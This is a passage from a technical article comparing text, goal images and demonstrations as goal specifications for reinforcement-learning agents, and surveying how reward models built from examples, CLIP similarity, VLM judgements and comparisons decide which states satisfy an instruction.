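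The formula also counts two Ls one cell apart as just as different as two in opposite corners. *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) uses a version that scores the similarity of each pair of outcomes from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. It puts the scores for n outcomes in a table, divides them by n and computes the entropy from the table's eigenvalues. For two outcomes with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the effective number is 2 when s = 0, 1.22 when s = 0.9 and 1 when s = 1. In Lintunen's example, eight random skills whose paths overlapped heavily had an effective number of 2.6, and eight trained skills had 7.6. The user has to choose the similarity function, so the result again depends on which differences that person considers important.

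### Generating several goals from one instruction

An agent can be built to target more of the states that satisfy a description. In *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation*, a simulated robot arm faces a red, a green and a blue block. Nine yes-or-no facts describe the scene: whether each of the three pairs is close together, and whether each block is above each of the others. These facts have 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and the arm can reach 35 of them. The arm first learns to reach all 35 without any language. A separate network, the goal generator, then learns from 5,000 examples, each with a starting arrangement, a final arrangement and a sentence about one change between them, such as "get red above green". The generator also takes a random input, which varies the targets it produces.

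On average, 16.7 of the 35 reachable arrangements fit a given start and sentence, so the sentence narrows the outcome by only about one bit. The training examples contained just 3.4 of the 16.7, so the generator had to infer the rest. Two scores test whether it did so. One is the share of its targets that fit the sentence, and the other is the share of all fitting arrangements that appear in 100 samples. Both were between 0.90 and 0.99 on five test sets, some of which used sentences or starting arrangements absent from training.

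Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, a fuller account of the same system, measured how varied the results were. They gave the agent each of 102 instructions 50 times and counted the different arrangements it achieved. The average was 15.6 per instruction, with a range from 7.8 to 23. They also trained an agent that turns sentences directly into actions. It never learned to stack blocks, so they compared the two agents only on the instructions it could carry out. On those, it averaged 4.2 different arrangements, against 17.1 for the agent with the generator. When told to put the red block close to the green one, the direct agent pushes it there, while the generator may propose a pyramid or a stack of three.

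These are plain counts, so they give little information about how evenly the agent used the arrangements. If 50 attempts produce 15 arrangements, the effective number of arrangements can range from 3.8 (when one arrangement accounts for 36 attempts) to 15.

The variety was useful because the agent could choose another target after a failure. Its success rate rose from 89% on the first attempt to 99% within five attempts, while the direct agent stayed at 76%. This has no downside for someone who accepts any arrangement that fits the sentence. Someone with an unstated preference would get an unwanted arrangement more often than with the direct agent for some instructions and less often for others, depending on which arrangements the direct agent tends to produce.

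The result also depended on using the nine yes-or-no facts as targets. When Akakzia and colleagues trained the generator to produce exact block coordinates instead, its targets covered at most 6% of the matching arrangements on any test set. On the two test sets with sentences absent from training, none of its targets matched the description.

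## How text goals differ from goal images and demonstrations

With four red and four blue blocks, "build an L-like shape from red blocks" fits 574,560 arrangements. A picture of the upright L from the first example matches only one:

```
 R . . . B
 R . . . .
 R R . B .
 . . . . .
 B . . . B
```

By that count, text is far more ambiguous than an image. How much this matters depends on which outcomes the person setting the goal would accept and which ones earn a reward under each kind of goal.

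### Rewards from a goal image

The simplest reward based on a goal image compares the current view x with the picture g pixel by pixel:

r(x, g) = −‖x − g‖²

The reward is 0 for a perfect match and falls as the pixels diverge. A similar rule for the grid subtracts one point for every cell whose contents differ from the picture:

| Arrangement | Test of the sentence | Image reward |
|---|---|---|
| The pictured grid | 1 | 0 |
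| Red blocks in a straight column, blue blocks as pictured | 0 | −2 |
| The same L one cell to the right, blue blocks as pictured | 1 | −6 |
| The pictured L, all four blue blocks moved to empty cells | 1 | −8 |

Suppose the text goal is to arrange the red blocks in an L, and a goal image shows one such L. A reward based on similarity to the image can score a straight column higher than a correct L that is one cell away from the pictured one. It also gives the blue blocks as much weight as the red ones, although the text doesn't mention them.

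The picture *over-specifies* the goal by including details that its author doesn't care about. It supplies all 26.2 bits needed to pick out one arrangement, while the sentence supplies 7.0. If the author only wants a red L, the other 19 or so bits describe incidental details of the scene. A picture that shows the agent adds another 4.6 bits because it also specifies which of the 25 cells the agent should stand in.

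In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) tested goal images on a simulated robot arm at a table with a drawer, a tap and two mugs. They gave the robot a picture with the target object in the right place, and it chose actions whose predicted result was closest to the picture in pixel distance. The robot did about as well as one acting at random, and it tended to copy the arm's position in the picture instead of moving the objects.

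A better measure of resemblance can remove some of the unwanted detail. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, use two pictures, one from before the task and one from after it. An encoder ψ, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, processes both pictures along with the robot's first view x₀ and its current view xₜ:

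score = cos(ψ(xₜ) − ψ(x₀), ψ(g_after) − ψ(g_before))

The score is high when the robot's scene has changed in the same direction as the pictures. Details that stay the same in both pictures largely cancel out, so two internet photos of a different microwave, closed and then open, can specify the goal. Cui and colleagues note that the method needs an obvious visual change and doesn't suit goals defined by position, which rules out the red L.

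Goal images can also be ambiguous. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) compares several ways to specify a goal for a robot that puts objects in order. It notes that a goal image doesn't determine the position of objects outside the view, and that it is a poor way to specify that one object should be inside another. A photo of a tidy kitchen with its drawers shut looks the same whether the spoons are in the drawer or in the bin, so a reward based on the image would be the same for both. The instruction "Put the spoons in the drawer" distinguishes the two cases, although the reward model still needs evidence of where the spoons went.

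The same effect occurs in the grid if the camera misses the bottom row. The two hidden blue blocks could occupy any two of five cells, so 10 arrangements match the picture. Batra and colleagues suggest using a series of images from well-chosen camera positions to resolve the ambiguity.

Exact matches are also harder to achieve outside a simple grid. *DAIL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from instructions, notes that a specific goal state is hard to reproduce when the environment is partly random or the agent sees only part of it. An exact test would then give almost no reward, even to an agent that reliably does what the goal's author intended.

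### Rewards from a demonstration

Because a demonstration also shows the procedure, it can convey conditions such as not spilling the soup. Engineers can turn the recording into training in three main ways:

- They can reward the agent for staying close to the recorded states, frame by frame.
- They can infer a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be a good choice, and train on that.
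- They can skip the reward and train the policy to copy the recorded actions.

Suppose a person demonstrates the task by building the pictured L from top to bottom, walking around a blue block on the way and pausing before the last move. A reward that compares the agent with the demonstration frame by frame favours the order, the detour and the pause as well as the L, so an agent that finds a shorter route earns less reward.

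Inferring a reward function avoids rewarding the agent for matching every frame, but many reward functions fit the same recording. The person may have wanted the L in this corner, in any corner or anywhere on the grid. Its rotation may or may not matter, and the same is true of its colour. The blue blocks may have stayed put because the person wanted them to or because they weren't in the way. These choices alone give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 goals that fit one recording.

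The differences matter once the starting grid changes. If a blue block is in the top-left corner, the agent could move it and build there, or leave it and build somewhere else, and both fit the recording. A second demonstration with the L in another place and rotation would rule out some of the 24 goals, but as long as every demonstration uses red blocks, the agent can't tell whether the colour is essential.

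Yu and Mooney (2022), in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, built their experiment around ambiguous demonstrations. In one of their examples, a demonstration shows a robot putting a cup in a red container at the front left of the tray. If the containers then change places, the robot can't tell from the demonstration alone whether the cup belongs in the red container, the front one or the left one, but a single word in the instruction can specify which.

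Learners can also copy regularities that the demonstrator never intended. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) cites 2025 work by Xing and colleagues in which robot policies trained on data with little variety relied on visual patterns irrelevant to the task. If the blue blocks were at the right-hand edge in every recording, a policy might depend on that position.

### What text can state

Besides singling out what matters, such as colour and shape, a sentence can express several kinds of condition that one image can't.

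One difference is that text can describe a more general goal than an image can. Nair and colleagues give the example of a desk with several markers. A user can tell the robot to grasp any of them, while a goal image shows it holding a particular one. Text can also describe a goal without an end state, such as moving to the right indefinitely.

Text goals can also express negation. "Don't move the blue blocks" applies to every starting grid, while a picture with the blue blocks in their original places specifies the rule for only one. The picture also doesn't show whether moving the blocks is prohibited or they just happened to stay in place.

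Text can also state a purpose. The instruction "Clear some space so that I can work" applies to tables and objects that its author has never seen, but somebody or something must decide how much space is enough, as with the purpose-only instructions that Xu and Wu tested.

These limits apply to a single image. A set of pictures with red Ls in many places suggests that their location doesn't matter. Cui and colleagues average their score over several goal images, mainly to reduce noise. Batra and colleagues propose letting an agent explore environments in both goal and non-goal states to learn which differences matter. Both remedies need more material from the user, and the agent still has to infer a rule that the user could state directly in a sentence.

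Text goals also get longer as they get more precise. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of setting a table. "Put the utensils, the napkin, and the plate on the table" doesn't specify the layout. A picture shows the layout at once, but in words the user would have to say that the fork goes 2 cm to the right of the plate, and continue in that way for every object.

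So the claim that text is more ambiguous is true of end states, but it ignores how many of those states the author wants. Suppose that the blue blocks start where the picture shows them and that both tests are perfectly accurate. One rewards only an exact match with the picture, and the other rewards every state in which the short sentence is true:

| What the author accepts | Errors of the image test | Errors of the text test |
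|---|---|---|
| Only the pictured grid | None | 574,559 unwanted states rewarded |
| Any red L, with the blue blocks left in place | 55 wanted states unrewarded | 574,504 unwanted states rewarded |
| Any red L | 574,559 wanted states unrewarded | None |

The middle row contains 56 acceptable grids, because 40 of the 96 possible Ls would overlap a blue block. Adding "and leave the blue blocks where they are" to the sentence makes the text test exact. No single picture can be exact, because it would show only one of the 56 grids the author would accept.

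The text test's only errors here are false positives, and the image test's only errors are false negatives. But when the image reward is graded, over-specification can also cause false positives, as the straight column of red blocks shows.

### Direct comparisons

Experimental results are mixed on which form of goal works better. Most experiments give the goal to a policy as an input instead of computing a reward from it, so they test how well a robot can use each form.

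*Octo* (2024) describes a robot policy that accepts either text or goal images. On tasks with a WidowX robot arm, its success rate was 25% higher with goal images than with text. Nair and colleagues found the opposite. Their text reward came from a classifier that uses the first and current images to estimate whether the change completes the instruction. It gave a success rate of 56% across six simulated tasks. Image goals did about 30% worse, even with a similarity measure designed to match human perception.

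That second result is weak evidence about images in general. Nair and colleagues had trained the text classifier on 50,000 labelled episodes from the same simulated table, while the image measures received no training on the task. Some of the text reward's advantage must come from having learned which changes matter, and an image reward could learn this too if it were trained.

Cui and colleagues scored all forms of goal with the same method. They collected images from successful and failed attempts at tasks in a simulated kitchen, ranked them by similarity to a goal, and checked how many of the top 25 showed the task completed. They measured similarity with CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings.

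| Form of the goal | Correct images among the top 25 |
|---|---|
| Pictures of the same kitchen | 90.8% |
| Pictures from the internet | 60.7% |
| Drawings | 41.9% |
| Text | 9.8% |
| Random choice | 11.4% |

Text goals did no better than chance, and ambiguity can't explain this, because "open the microwave" is clear enough to distinguish an open microwave from a closed one. Text scored 46% on one cupboard door and at most 8% on every other task, so CLIP mostly failed to connect the words with the relevant change in the image. The choice of encoder also made a large difference when the goal stayed the same. With internet pictures as goals, the average score was 29.9% for ResNet, an older image network, and 60.7% for CLIP.

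Cui and colleagues used similarity to internet pictures as the reward for training policies on a fixed set of imperfect attempts. These policies reached 90.8% of an expert's return, compared with 80.7% for policies that copied the attempts.

Yu and Mooney compared text with demonstrations on 300 simulated tasks. Each scene had three objects and two containers, and the robot had to put the right object in the right container. The text was one sentence built from a template, and in the main experiment it identified both the object and the container. The demonstration came from a scene with a different layout, so it left the choice of container ambiguous.

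| Test condition | Text | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| New objects, colours and shapes | 17.1% | 20.8% |
| The same, with CLIP as the encoder | 14.4% | 3.5% |
| Familiar objects, new colours and shapes | 25.4% | 20.0% |
| Two identical objects, sentence doesn't say which | 18.4% | 27.5% |

In the first row, an ambiguous demonstration worked better than an unambiguous sentence. The sentence named objects that the policy had never encountered, while the demonstration showed the object itself. Text did better when the objects were familiar, and also with CLIP, whose image encoder distinguished the simulated demonstrations poorly. In every row, giving the robot both worked better than either alone.

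Making the sentence ambiguous (last row) did not lower the score relative to the first row, partly because the duplicate objects reveal which kind of object the robot should pick. But all these scores are low. A robot that handled objects perfectly and chose at random would succeed in one of six trials (16.7%), and a policy trained directly on the first row's test tasks reached 69.3%. Most failures therefore came from the difficulty of new tasks, which makes any effect of wording hard to see.

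For their main results, Yu and Mooney gave the encoder only the first and last frames of each 30-step demonstration, and they found that more frames did not help. The experiment therefore compares a sentence with a before-and-after pair of images and doesn't test whether seeing the procedure is useful.

Sundaresan and colleagues come closer to isolating ambiguity. They trained a policy on hand-drawn sketches of the desired scene, using the 80,000 recordings used to train an existing text-driven robot policy, and compared it with policies that take text or goal images. Human raters judged how well each robot's result matched the intended scene. The three policies did about equally well on straightforward tasks. When the instruction was ambiguous, the sketch policy's ratings were roughly twice the text policy's. When distracting objects were present, its ratings were 1.63 times those of the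 goal-image policy for spatial accuracy and 1.5 times for meaning.

We would expect this pattern if photographs over-specify the goal and text leaves it ambiguous. A sketch shows where things go, which the ambiguous sentence omits, and it can leave out irrelevant objects that a photograph would include. Text and images did well on the easy tasks, so a general weakness in their encoders is unlikely to explain the gaps.

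### Separating ambiguity from weak encoders

When text does worse than an image, the text may have left part of the goal unspecified, or the system may have failed to use the information in it. Hamm's (2026) master's thesis from Aachen, *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings*, offers several ways to distinguish these causes. Hamm trained a simulated robot arm to open and close a drawer, move objects and combine these actions, using CLIP-encoded images of the finished scene as goals. The two best policies succeeded in 76% and 70% of trials.

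Hamm then replaced each picture with a sentence, without training the policies further. Success fell to 25% and 34%. CLIP tends to place images and sentences in separate regions of its embedding space, so the policies received inputs unlike any they had trained on. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence of what the sentences left out.

Training on sentences narrowed the gap between text and image goals. With one goal for a whole task, text goals averaged 48% success and image goals 73%. When Hamm split the tasks into separate skills and gave a goal for each, text goals averaged 58% and image goals 54%. That 4-point lead for text is too small to mean much, since each average covers only two policies and five tasks, and success varied widely between tasks.

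In the next test, Hamm expressed the same facts about the goal either as a sentence encoded by CLIP or as a list of ones and zeros, such as 1 for "the drawer is closed". The sentences gave 48% on whole tasks and the lists gave 35%. On skills tested individually, the two results were almost equal. So a 13-point difference can arise even when neither form is more ambiguous than the other.

Two systems given the same kind of goal image can perform very differently. On the task of moving an object and then operating the drawer, a policy that worked from raw images succeeded every time, while the policies that received the image through CLIP averaged 35%. Ambiguity in the goal can't explain this gap, and the encoder may not explain all of it, because the systems also differed in other ways.

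Another approach is to turn the text instruction into a goal image. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) used image-editing models to draw the finished scene from the robot's current view and the instruction. Policies given these images outperformed policies given only text on chains of one to five steps. *GIFT* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added generated images to the instructions of an existing robot policy, which raised its success rate from 74.5% to 80.5% in one simulated setting and from 61.3% to 74.7% in another.

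The generated picture contains no new information about what the user wants, because the editing model receives only the scene and the sentence. The gains must come from giving the policy a target it can use more easily. The model has to draw the object somewhere, so it resolves the ambiguity, but only by guessing.

When an image editor turns an instruction into a goal image, any mistake in the image becomes part of the goal. Chatterjee and colleagues found that general-purpose editors sometimes moved or invented objects that the instruction didn't mention. A policy's success had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with whether the picture showed the right object in the right final state, and almost no relation to the picture's realism. Their own method first marks where the object is and where it should go, and training penalises changes elsewhere in the picture. This builds in a requirement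 that instructions often omit, that everything else should stay as it is. On five-step chains, one of their models gave a success rate of 30.9%, compared with 4.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image.

A system may also recognise the words but fail to act on them. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examined robot policies whose instructions had been changed to name a different object. The new target could be recovered from the policies' internal activity, yet the robots often kept pursuing the original object. A more precise instruction would not solve this problem.

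Text does affect a policy's success when the scene doesn't determine the goal and the policy uses the words. In one part of the LIBERO robot benchmark, ten tasks share the same scene. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) removed the instructions from a policy trained on demonstrations of these tasks, and success dropped to about 9%, close to a random choice among the ten goals. With the instructions, the policy identified the right task every time.

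The most direct way to separate the causes is to check whether the description was true at the end of each failed trial. Hamm did this for the 21 failures among 50 trials with text goals. In 14, the robot made a mistake such as missing its grasp, pushing the wrong object or leaving the drawer untouched. Two more failed because of faults in the simulation. In the remaining five, the robot reached the goal as described, but the result failed the benchmark's test of exact positions. Hamm classes these five as scoring errors, but they also fit the definition of an unstated condition, because the description did not specify the positions that the benchmark required.

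## How a reward model decides which states match

The benchmark in Hamm's five disputed trials could test exact positions because somebody had programmed it to. A reward model that starts from a sentence must get its test another way. It can learn from examples of finished states, measure how well an image fits the sentence, use a VLM's judgement, or apply a formal rule that a language model wrote from the text. The choice affects which states the reward model accepts and whether they all earn the same reward, as they would under the membership test for Γ(c).

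### Learning from examples of finished states

AGILE (Bahdanau et al., 2018) trains a policy network and a reward model network at the same time. The reward model, called the *discriminator*, takes an instruction c and an image s of the grid, and outputs D(c, s), the probability that s is a finished state for c.

The discriminator learns from two kinds of data. The positive examples come from a fixed collection of instructions paired with finished grids. The negative examples are states that the agent recently visited, paired with the instruction it was following. Training minimises this loss:

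L = average of −log D(c, s) over the examples + average of −log(1 − D(c, s)) over the agent's states

The first term is small when the discriminator assigns the examples a high probability, and the second is small when it assigns the agent's states a low probability. The agent receives a reward of 1 in every state where D(c, s) is above 0.5, and 0 elsewhere.

This works while the agent is incompetent, since nearly all its states really are unfinished. Once it succeeds, its correct grids enter the data as negative examples. To see the effect, let p be a state's share of the examples and q its share of the agent's record. The state contributes −p log D − q log(1 − D) to the loss, which is smallest when

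D = p / (p + q)

An ideal discriminator would therefore reward a state only if it is more common among the examples than in the agent's record.

Ignoring the blue blocks, the small grid has 64 possible compact Ls. Suppose the examples cover them equally and the agent completes the same L halfway through every episode, so that this L makes up half its record. A discriminator that distinguishes all 64 assigns this L D = (1/64) / (1/64 + 1/2) = 0.03, so it earns no reward, though the other 63 still would. A discriminator that treats all Ls alike assigns it D = 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 0.67, which is only a little above the cut-off. A real network falls between these extremes, so this way of labelling favours matching states that the agent has rarely produced.

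Bahdanau and colleagues address this problem by discarding likely successes. Before each update, they rank the agent's states by D and keep only the lowest-scoring ones as negative examples. Keeping the lowest 25% worked best. When they kept more, learning started faster but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps.

The rule can discard failures that the discriminator needs to learn from. If half of the recorded states are successes, discarding the top three quarters removes all of them, along with the half of the failures that look most like successes. Those failures might include near misses such as a straight row of red blocks.

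### What AGILE learned

Bahdanau and colleagues first tried AGILE on 990 instructions about spatial relations, for which they had a programmed test. The agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. An agent trained on the programmed reward, with reward prediction as an extra task, reached 99.9%. AGILE did equally well on instructions held out of training, so it had not just memorised the training instructions.

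In the first 20 million steps, between 20% and 50% of the discriminator's rewards were false positives, depending on how many states Bahdanau and colleagues discarded, while false negatives stayed below 3%. Yet AGILE learned faster than the same algorithm with the programmed reward and no auxiliary task. They suggest that the early false positives helped by giving the agent easy rewards first and harder ones later, but they did not test this explanation separately.

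The examples determine which meaning of "above" AGILE learns. It learned the narrow one, but examples with the circle anywhere higher would have taught it the wide one. Accidental patterns in the examples can also change which states the discriminator accepts. If every example L were in the left half of the grid, the discriminator could learn to reject Ls on the right, and a reader could not tell this from the instruction.

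Bahdanau and colleagues avoided such patterns in the building task by generating shapes in random positions, rotations and colours. The agent made the right arrangement in 58% of the 200 evaluation episodes. It succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks and 24% of those with eight, where half the blocks were the wrong colour for the task. When it failed, it had usually worked towards the right shape, but the other blocks got in its way and it could not recover. That suggests a weak policy more than a weak reward model, although the researchers had no programmed test for this task to measure the discriminator's errors. The result also comes from the best of ten training runs, chosen by how much reward the discriminator gave it, not by human judgement.

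The reward model remained useful after red squares became immovable and the agent's old solutions stopped working. The agent partially recovered, from 52% to 69.3%, and needed no new examples to do so because the meaning of "above" had not changed, even though the agent had to reach the goal differently.

### Learning from whole demonstrations

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, used demonstrations instead of finished states. Their agent moves through simulated houses and follows commands such as "go to the fruit bowl" or "move the cup to the bed". The method infers a reward function from the demonstrations, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It repeats three steps:

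1. Compute the best policy under the current reward function.
2. Compare how often that policy and the demonstrations visit each state and take each action.
3. Raise the reward where the demonstrations go more often, and lower it where the policy does.

The reward function only has to produce the right route, which is a weaker requirement than identifying the finished state. In tasks that involved moving an object, for example, a common error was to reward the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down.

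In houses absent from training, the reward learned by Fu and colleagues led to success in 36.4% of tasks, against 8.5% for a policy that copied the demonstrator's actions. AGILE scored 15.1%, but the comparison is unfair because Fu and colleagues computed the best policy for their reward exactly, while AGILE had to find one by trial and error. Their reward led to only 8.0% success when an ordinary learning algorithm had to explore without help.

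One example house has two beds, which makes "move the cup to the bed" ambiguous. The reward network receives the command and a view in which each object has a label such as "bed". It has little basis for distinguishing the beds, so it would probably reward either one, or give a higher reward to the one whose surroundings look more like the bedrooms in its training data.

### Similarity between a sentence and an image

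Collecting examples for each environment is laborious, and CLIP's embeddings, the lists of numbers it produces for sentences and images, offered a way to avoid it. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the alignment between the two embeddings directly as the reward:

R(s) = (g · s) / (‖g‖ ‖s‖)

Here g is the embedding of the sentence and s is the embedding of the current image. R is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and decreases as the angle grows.

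Researchers trained a simulated humanoid on single sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It learned five of eight poses with 100% success: kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It managed "hands on hips" in 64% of trials and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. One of the researchers judged the trials, counting one as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time.

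Unlike the membership test, this reward varies among states that match the description. The sentence about kneeling is true of a robot on one knee or two, upright or sitting on its heels. CLIP gives each of these poses a slightly different score, and training teaches the robot to increase that score.

The red L shows how much a slight difference can matter. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent can complete one L at step 15 of a 45-step episode, or another at step 17. CLIP's scores, which are invented for this example, are 0.20 for an unfinished grid, 0.29 for the first L and 0.31 for the second.

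| | First L (step 15) | Second L (step 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Return with the membership test | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| Return with the similarity score | 9.37 | 9.64 |

With the membership test, the agent builds the first L because it can finish that one sooner. With the similarity score, it takes two more steps to build the second L, because scoring 0.02 higher at every later step outweighs the delay. Nobody asked for the second L in particular, so building it wastes a little time if the author would accept either. If the author prefers the first but hasn't said so, training teaches the agent to build the wrong one.

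An experiment by Rocamonde and colleagues shows that the score depends on things the sentence doesn't specify. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of trials. With the same sentence and task, more realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. The choice of CLIP model mattered even more. The largest model they tried led to 100% success at kneeling, and the three smaller ones led to 0%.

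### Removing irrelevant detail from the score

Rocamonde and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of irrelevant detail with a second sentence that describes the scene in its default state, such as "a humanoid robot". They call the method *goal-baseline regularization*. It draws a line through the embedding b of this default description and the embedding g of the goal, and moves the image's embedding s towards its nearest point on that line. With all three embeddings scaled to length 1, the reward is

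R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the nearest point on the line and α, between 0 and 1, controls how far s moves. At α = 0 this equals the cosine, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2(s · g) for vectors of length 1. At α = 1 only the position along the line counts.

The effect on two kneeling poses depends on how their embeddings differ. If the difference is entirely perpendicular to the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling", its influence on the reward is multiplied by (1 − α)², so a quarter of it remains at α = 0.5. But if CLIP places one pose further along the line, the method preserves the preference for that pose. It can therefore remove a preference for one background over another and still leave a preference for the most typical way to kneel.

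For the kneeling task, a moderate α brought the reward closer to human labels of which images showed success, especially for small models. The results for the eight poses did not use α.

*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the underlying problem persists. It plots CLIP's embeddings of images from five simulated robot tasks, each seen from three camera angles. The images cluster by camera angle rather than by task. When a robot arm correctly pressed a button, the score fluctuated and sometimes fell as the arm approached its goal.

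Zhou and colleagues retrained the image encoder to separate the scene from the viewpoint, split each task into stages, and applied a similar projection to both text and images. The image projection needs a picture of each stage's goal, which the team collected by hand or generated automatically. Their method outperformed earlier VLM rewards on eight tasks, but it loses some of the generality of text because each picture shows only one way to finish the stage.

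*Subgoals as Compass* (2026) adds information that the final goal leaves out by using CLIP and a few labelled images to recognise a series of sub-goals in order. In a grid world, this produced better policies than scoring the final goal alone. However, if the instruction allows several orders, fixing one excludes valid ways to complete the task.

### From a score to a yes or no

A cut-off removes the ranking among accepted states. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compare the image with the goal and with a list of *negative prompts*, which are descriptions of other goals. They turn the similarities into a probability for the goal l:

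p(l) = exp(sim(s, l)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(s, l′)/τ)

The sum covers the goal and all the negative prompts. A smaller τ makes the probability more sensitive to differences in similarity. If p(l) is above a cut-off β, the reward is 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

In this example the goal is "an L of red blocks", the negative prompts are "a row of red blocks" and "a square of red blocks", and τ is 0.01. The similarities are again invented:

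| State | Similarity to L | To row | To square | p(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright L | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Sideways L | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Straight row | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The plain similarity score would give the straight row as much reward as the sideways L, but the comparison with "a row" separates them. With β at 0.5, both Ls earn 1 and the row earns 0, so the agent again has no reason to prefer one L over the other except the time each takes. With β at 0.8, the sideways L earns 0, even though the sentence is true of it.

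The result also depends on the list of negative prompts. An upright L made of orange blocks would fit all three descriptions less well. If the three similarities fall by the same amount, p(L) stays at 0.94 and the orange L passes, because no negative prompt mentions another colour. Adding "an L of orange blocks" to the list would help exclude it. Baumli and colleagues took their negative prompts from the other tasks in the environment, which helps distinguish those tasks from each other but does little for conditions that none of them mentions.

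The wording of the goal also mattered. When the task was to open an app on an Android phone, agents did better with "Screenshot of [app] on Android" than with "Open [app]", though a person would expect the same result from both. Baumli and colleagues suspect that CLIP responds better to descriptions of a finished state because it learned from image captions, which rarely contain commands.

Zhou and colleagues use a softer cut-off. They set the threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores from the first 10,000 steps of training, when the agent mostly acts at random. Scores below it shrink towards 0 and scores above it rise towards 1. This stops the agent from collecting small rewards for irrelevant movements. It also reduces the preference among states well above the threshold, without removing it.

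### Asking a model for a verdict or a progress score

When the reward is a VLM's yes-or-no answer, every accepted state gets the same amount, but how the model interprets the instruction has to be inferred from its answers. Finding out whether it interprets "above" as "directly above" requires testing it on images.

A progress score gives the agent more to learn from. Lee and colleagues use five levels for the state at the end of an episode:

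| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change towards the goal |
| 3 | Good progress, but major or multiple requirements are violated |
| 4 | Right region and intent, but one minor requirement is missed |
| 5 | All requirements are satisfied |

In simulation, VLMs were trained to predict either success alone or progress, and policies were then trained on those predictions. Policies trained on predicted progress learned almost as fast as those trained on the simulator's true reward, while policies trained on predicted success did much worse.

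However, a progress score also rewards states outside the satisfying set. Suppose one policy always ends with a near miss, which scores 4. Another completes the task in 70% of episodes and achieves nothing in the rest, so it averages 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. The progress score favours the first policy, even though it never succeeds. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure would favour the second, by 0.7 to 0. The scale also relies on distinguishing major from minor requirements, but instructions rarely specify which are which.

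The training data determine which states the model scores as matching an instruction. Lee and colleagues started with recordings of successful demonstrations, all with a score of 5, so the model had few failures to learn from. They created more failures by cutting recordings short, which produced unfinished attempts, and by pairing recordings with different instructions, which produced mismatches. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and none on "clean the pot on the stove".

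These additions reduced the smaller model's average error on the five-point scale from 1.45 to 0.85. Policies trained on more accurate scores also performed better, with a correlation of 0.83 in simulation.

Another VLM checked the artificial examples and discarded the ambiguous ones. This reduces labeling errors but also removes cases where the wording allows more than one answer. For the test set, people then removed every example whose score they could not confirm. The benchmark therefore measures how well models score clear cases. Even on those, the average error of GPT-5, a 2025 model, varied widely, from 0.28 on one robot dataset to 1.37 on another.

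### Asking a model to compare two states

It is often easier to say which of two images is closer to a goal than to give each a score. Zakharov and Whiteson (2025), in *GoalLadder*, build a reward from such comparisons:

1. The agent runs an episode, and a VLM compares some of its images with the best one found so far.
2. An image that looks closer to the goal joins a list of up to ten candidates. If the VLM sees no difference, the method discards the new image.
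3. The VLM compares pairs of candidates, and each candidate gains or loses points under the Elo system used to rate chess players.
4. Every 5,000 steps, the candidate with the highest rating becomes the target.
5. The agent earns more reward the closer its current image is to the target.

The ratings limit the damage from a single wrong answer. In the Elo system, a candidate with rating eᵢ has an expected score of

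Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((eⱼ − eᵢ)/400))

against a candidate with rating eⱼ. A win between equals moves each rating by 16 points, so a poor image has to win repeatedly to reach the top.

On seven simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, the agents succeeded about 95% of the time on average, compared with about 45% for the best competing method that used a VLM. The robot tasks required about 4,500 VLM queries on average.

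The final step turns the text goal into a goal image. Another network compresses each image to 16 numbers, and the reward depends on the distance between these lists. Zakharov and Whiteson scale the result to lie between 0 and 1, then raise it to the 20th power. A scaled score of 0.95 becomes a reward of 0.36, and 0.90 becomes 0.12.

This does little harm with a drawer, because most pictures of an open drawer look alike. With the red L, however, the first L that the agent happens to build early in training can become the target, and a later L is not added to the list if the VLM rates it equally good. The agent would then earn the full reward only for recreating that one picture, with the blue blocks in the same places, even though hundreds of thousands of states match.

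*VLM-AR3L* (2026) trains a network on a VLM's preferences between images and rewards improvement from one state to the next, instead of giving each state a fixed value. The paper reports that fixed values fail in cyclic tasks. If an agent is supposed to keep walking around a track, no point is closest to the goal, but each step can still be an improvement on the one before.

### Translating the sentence into rules

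The final approach uses a language model to turn the instruction into a formal test. For "put a red circle above a blue square", it could write either of these rules, with rows numbered from the top:

```
Narrow:  circle.row == square.row - 1  and  circle.column == square.column
Wide:    circle.row <  square.row
```

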